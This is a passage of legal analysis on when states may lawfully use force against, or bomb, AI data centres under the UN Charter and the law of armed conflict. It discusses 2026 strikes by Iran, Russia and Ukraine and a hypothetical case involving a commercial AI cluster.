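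### Authorisation by the Security Council

The Security Council can authorise force even if no armed attack has occurred. Under Article 39 of the Charter it may determine that a situation threatens the peace, and under Article 42 it may authorise force if it considers other measures, such as sanctions, inadequate. The threat need not come from a state or from anyone's hostile intent. In 2014 the Council determined that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was a threat to international peace and security, though it did not authorise force in response.

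An AI project that nobody could control might qualify in the same way. Security Council authorisation is therefore a much better legal basis than self-defence when states fear losing control of an AI. The Council could also begin by demanding that the host state suspend training and admit inspectors, as it did in 2006 when it told Iran to suspend uranium enrichment.

The main obstacle to a Security Council resolution authorising force is the veto. A resolution needs nine of fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can block it. The United States and China, which have the leading AI developers, could each veto action against their own companies. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from a vote on force. A resolution would be easier to pass against a project in a smaller state, unless a permanent member protected that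 state or a company from a permanent member owned the cluster.

Since 2022, the General Assembly has had to hold a debate whenever a permanent member casts a veto. It can recommend a response, but it is doubtful whether a recommendation could make an otherwise unlawful strike lawful.

### When a data centre is a military objective

The law of armed conflict applies once one state bombs another, even if neither declares war. Just Security's article on the Amazon strikes treats Iran's bombardment of the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain as the start of an armed conflict with both countries.

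Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects civilians in war, divides objects into two categories. States may attack military objectives but not civilian objects. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined the treaty, but customary law contains the same definition. An object is a military objective only if it meets two conditions at the time of the attack:

1. It contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use.
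2. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers the attacker a definite military advantage.

For a data centre, the important words are "use", meaning what the site does now, and "purpose", meaning its intended future use. Just Security gives military planning, intelligence processing and running military AI as examples of an effective contribution. Storing personnel records for civilian employees with no military role is not one.

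A data centre can be a lawful target only if the site itself serves the army or is intended to do so in future. A contract between the developer and the army is not enough. If the army runs the developer's model on its own servers, the developer's data centre does not become a target merely because the model came from there. Having trained a military model at the site in the past is not enough either.

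A cluster that is still training a model raises the question of purpose, meaning its intended future use. In Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, Schmitt requires evidence reliable enough for a reasonable commander to conclude that the enemy will put the object to military use. A signed order to install the new model in missile-defence systems might meet that standard, but the mere possibility that an army will buy a general-purpose model would not.

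Labelling a site critical infrastructure does not protect it. Schmitt writes in Just Security that words such as "critical" and "essential" have no legal effect here. A hospital's data centre and an online shop's warehouse are both civilian objects unless they meet the two conditions. The label could even hurt the host state. If the state publicly called a cluster critical because its armed forces depended on it, an enemy could cite that statement as evidence of military use.

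The attacker must assess each site separately. In July 2026, Ukraine struck two warehouses belonging to the online retailer Wildberries, which it said supplied drone components. The Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* argues that common ownership alone does not make the company's other warehouses targets. An attacker therefore could not treat all of a developer's clusters as targets just because one of them serves the army.

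The United States interprets "military action" more broadly than most states do, so that it covers objects that sustain an enemy's ability to fight, such as oil exports that pay for the war. On that view, an enemy could argue that a developer whose foreign sales earned billions was a lawful target even if no soldier used its models. Most states reject this argument because it could cover nearly every profitable business. The United States has good reason to reconsider its interpretation because many of the world's most valuable AI companies are based there.

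Fear of a catastrophe does not easily make a data centre a military objective. The attacker must gain a military advantage, and preventing an accident is not one in the ordinary sense. If a training site contributed nothing to the enemy's military action, a state at war could not lawfully bomb it solely for fear that an enemy company would lose control of its model.

Under the prevailing view, an attacker must treat an object as civilian if in doubt about its status. Certainty is rarely possible, so a commander has to weigh the remaining doubt against the value of the target and the harm a mistake would cause. This matters for data centres because an outsider can see the building but usually not what its servers are doing.

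### Buildings shared by soldiers and civilians

Many data centres serve armed forces and civilians at once. Such a "dual-use" building can be a military objective however much civilians use it, but the extent of civilian use can affect whether an attack on it is proportionate. An attack is unlawful if the expected civilian deaths, civilian injuries and damage to civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates.

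States disagree about whether damage to civilian servers inside a targeted data centre counts towards proportionality. The United States and Israel regard an indivisible building as a military objective in its entirety, so they do not count damage to its civilian parts. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) thinks the attacker must count that damage and try to spare those parts. On either view, harm to people inside and to civilian buildings nearby counts.

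Suppose an army uses 2,000 of the 100,000 chips in a building to plan its operations. At the assumed price of $30,000 a chip, the other 98,000 are worth $2.94 billion. An attacker following the ICRC's view would have to weigh the loss of those chips against the military advantage, while one following the American and Israeli view would not. If the army kept its chips in a separate hall on the same campus, only that hall would be a target, and the attacker would have to weigh harm to the other halls under either view.

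Some lawyers would assess the parts of a target separately. Schmitt thinks that if an attacker can identify the part of a structure in military use and hit only that part, the rest remains civilian. The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* divides a data centre into its buildings and support systems, its servers and network equipment, and its data and applications, and would assess each. Lawyers disagree about whether data counts as an object. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* raises the question of whether the data in a shared data centre could itself be a lawful target.

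The indirect harm from an attack can matter more than the damage to the servers. If an outage stops medical care, the attacker must count the deaths it could reasonably have foreseen. Inconvenience does not count, and it is unsettled whether a system's loss of functionality counts when nobody is physically harmed. In a war, the disruption to the 50 million users in the test cases might therefore count for little unless some of them depended on the model for their health or safety.

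The attacker must also take feasible precautions. In the ICRC's view, these may include using a cyber operation that affects only the military servers. The defending state must also take feasible steps to protect its civilians. South Korea keeps its military data in a dedicated centre, and Amazon supplies the US Defense Department with self-contained modules. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) warns that placing military data and models in a shared commercial cloud makes civilian infrastructure a more plausible target. *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) stresses that governments' peacetime decisions about where to put data centres and how to protect them may determine the risks to civilians in a later war.

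### Iran's strikes on Amazon

Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began a new war against Iran. A drone soon damaged a third in Bahrain, apparently by striking nearby, and may have been aimed at something else. The Intercept (2026) described these as the first deliberate attacks on private data centres in military history.

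The strikes caused fires and power cuts, and putting out the fires caused water damage. People in the Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery apps, and the two sites were still not working normally on 11 March.

Iranian state television said that the Revolutionary Guards had attacked the data centres to identify their role in supporting enemy military and intelligence activities. This is a poor legal justification because, as Just Security points out, an attacker must establish a building's military role before attacking it. A more plausible explanation is that Iran suspected the centres were being used militarily but was not certain.

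No public evidence shows whether any army used the data centres. The US military relies on Amazon's cloud, but it generally requires contractors to keep its data in the United States or on its own premises unless an official authorises an exception. The strikes were unlawful if the centres had no military use and almost certainly would not acquire one. They might have been lawful if Iran had good evidence of military use, but too little is known about the military advantage and the civilian harm to judge proportionality.

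Ten days after the attacks, the Iranian news agency Tasnim warned that American companies that had supplied technology to Israel's military were legitimate targets, according to SMEX, a digital rights organisation in Beirut. Supplying an army does not make every building a company owns a military objective. SMEX argues that data centres should never be lawful targets. That rule would give civilians more protection, but it is hard to reconcile with Article 52 when an army runs its operations from the building.

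Even if the sites were military objectives, Iran would have needed a legal basis under the UN Charter for using force against the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, such as proof that those states had taken part in the attack on Iran.

### The October exchange between Russia and Ukraine

Russia began a series of strikes on Ukrainian data centres in September 2026. On 25 September it hit a Kyiv office building that housed a Datagroup centre, but the company kept its services running from backup sites. A strike the next day forced a Cosmonova centre to shut down, which interrupted several television channels, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). By 8 October, Russian forces had damaged or destroyed data centres belonging to at least eight companies.

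Ukraine responded with drone strikes on Yandex. On 8 October the drones shut down the company's site at Sasovo, where nobody was hurt. By the next day they had disabled part of a second site, in the Kaluga region, and on 11 October they took a third, near Vladimir, offline. Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026) reports that the drones' maker described the Kaluga site as Yandex's largest, with a design capacity of 63 megawatts. Later that week Ukraine hit a data centre under construction for Sberbank, Russia's largest bank.

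The Sasovo strike affected many people outside the AI industry. It disrupted services at a bank, a mobile operator and Russian Railways, according to Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’* (2026). Digital Economic Security Lab's *Data centre warfare* (2026) reports that the outages also affected airport websites and glucose monitors. It also identifies organisations in Central Asia, Belarus and Moldova that use Yandex's email and domain-name services. Ukraine was less exposed because it had moved critical government and banking systems abroad in 2022.

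Milanovic and Schmitt's *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Just Security, 2026) examines the two governments' justifications. Russia's defence ministry said that centres belonging to Omega Telecom and Kyivstar had provided fast internet to Ukraine's armed forces, according to Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026). On 6 October it said four more centres had also served those forces, according to Sputnik's *Russia Hits Data Centers in Major Ukrainian Cities* (2026). This is the right kind of argument under Article 52, but Russia would need evidence for each building, and each strike would have to be proportionate. Meeting both conditions would not make Russia's invasion lawful.

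President Volodymyr Zelensky presented Ukraine's strikes as retaliation, saying "We hit back" and that he could not give all the details. Retaliation cannot justify attacking a civilian object in this war, because Russia and Ukraine have both joined Additional Protocol I, which prohibits such reprisals. Ukraine has a right to defend itself against Russia's invasion, but it still has to show that each Yandex site contributed to Russian military action. The strikes may have met that test, but the reason Zelensky gave does not show that they did.

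The damage to Russian AI is also not enough by itself. *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Sasovo housed two of the three supercomputers that train YandexGPT. If Russian forces used the model, or had firm plans to, disrupting its training could offer a military advantage. Slowing a commercial chatbot would be an economic advantage, which does not count as a military one. The Sberbank site was not yet working, so Ukraine would have to rely on evidence that the site was intended for military use.

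CNA's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data centre in attack on AI ambitions* (2026) presented one of Ukraine's drone strikes on Russian data centres as an attack on AI development. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) added that Russia's AI industry was already short of chips and electricity. The Council on Foreign Relations expected the strikes to have little effect on the global AI race because Russia was, by one Russian university's estimate, three to five years behind the United States and China.

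### What wartime strikes show about peacetime sabotage

Iran and Russia alleged military use and Ukraine invoked retaliation, all during an armed conflict. None of the three governments appears to have claimed a right to destroy a data centre on the ground that the AI inside was too dangerous. The strikes are therefore very weak evidence of a customary right to sabotage AI projects in peacetime. The definition of a military objective does not justify peacetime sabotage either, because it limits what states may attack during an armed conflict and does not give them a right to start one.

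The strikes give governments some evidence of the consequences of attacking a data centre. Before October, an attacker might have said that it could not foresee an effect on glucose monitors. That claim would be less convincing now, at least for an attack on a large cloud site.

OBrien (2026), in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, expects states to attack data centres in conflicts short of war too, as they learn how important the sites are. He may well be right, but such attacks would change the law only if the attackers openly defended them as lawful and other states accepted the claim.

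### Case 5

The missile strike in case 5 is unlawful under both bodies of law. The host state has not attacked anyone, nothing suggests that it is about to, and the Security Council has not authorised force. The site is also a civilian object, because it trains a commercial model and serves the public, and there is no evidence that the armed forces use it or plan to. A commander who ordered the strike knowing that the site was civilian could be guilty of a war crime.

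Changing the facts can alter one answer without altering the other, as the table shows.

| Facts | May the acting state use force against the host state? | May it attack the site? |
|---|---|---|
| Case 5 as it stands | No | No |
| The host state's army plans its operations on the cluster but has attacked nobody | No | Possibly, if a conflict exists and the attack is proportionate |
| The host state has invaded the acting state, but the site serves only civilians | Yes, in self-defence | No |
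| The host state has invaded, and its army directs the invasion from the cluster | Yes, in self-defence | Probably, with feasible precautions and proportionate harm |

In the second row, the war is illegal, but an individual strike might still comply with the law of armed conflict. The acting state would owe reparation for the whole attack, but its pilots would not commit a war crime merely by bombing the cluster.

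The developer's staff are civilians in every row of the table. Even if the army used the site, working there as an engineer would not by itself make someone a lawful target, and the attacker would have to count the expected deaths. It might reduce those deaths by striking at night, when fewer people were at work.

A strike that destroys a site and kills its staff is an armed attack on almost any view. In case 5, the host state therefore gains the right of self-defence that the acting state lacked. The host state could strike the acting state's missile launchers to prevent another attack, but it could not retaliate by bombing a commercial AI cluster there unless the cluster was a military objective.
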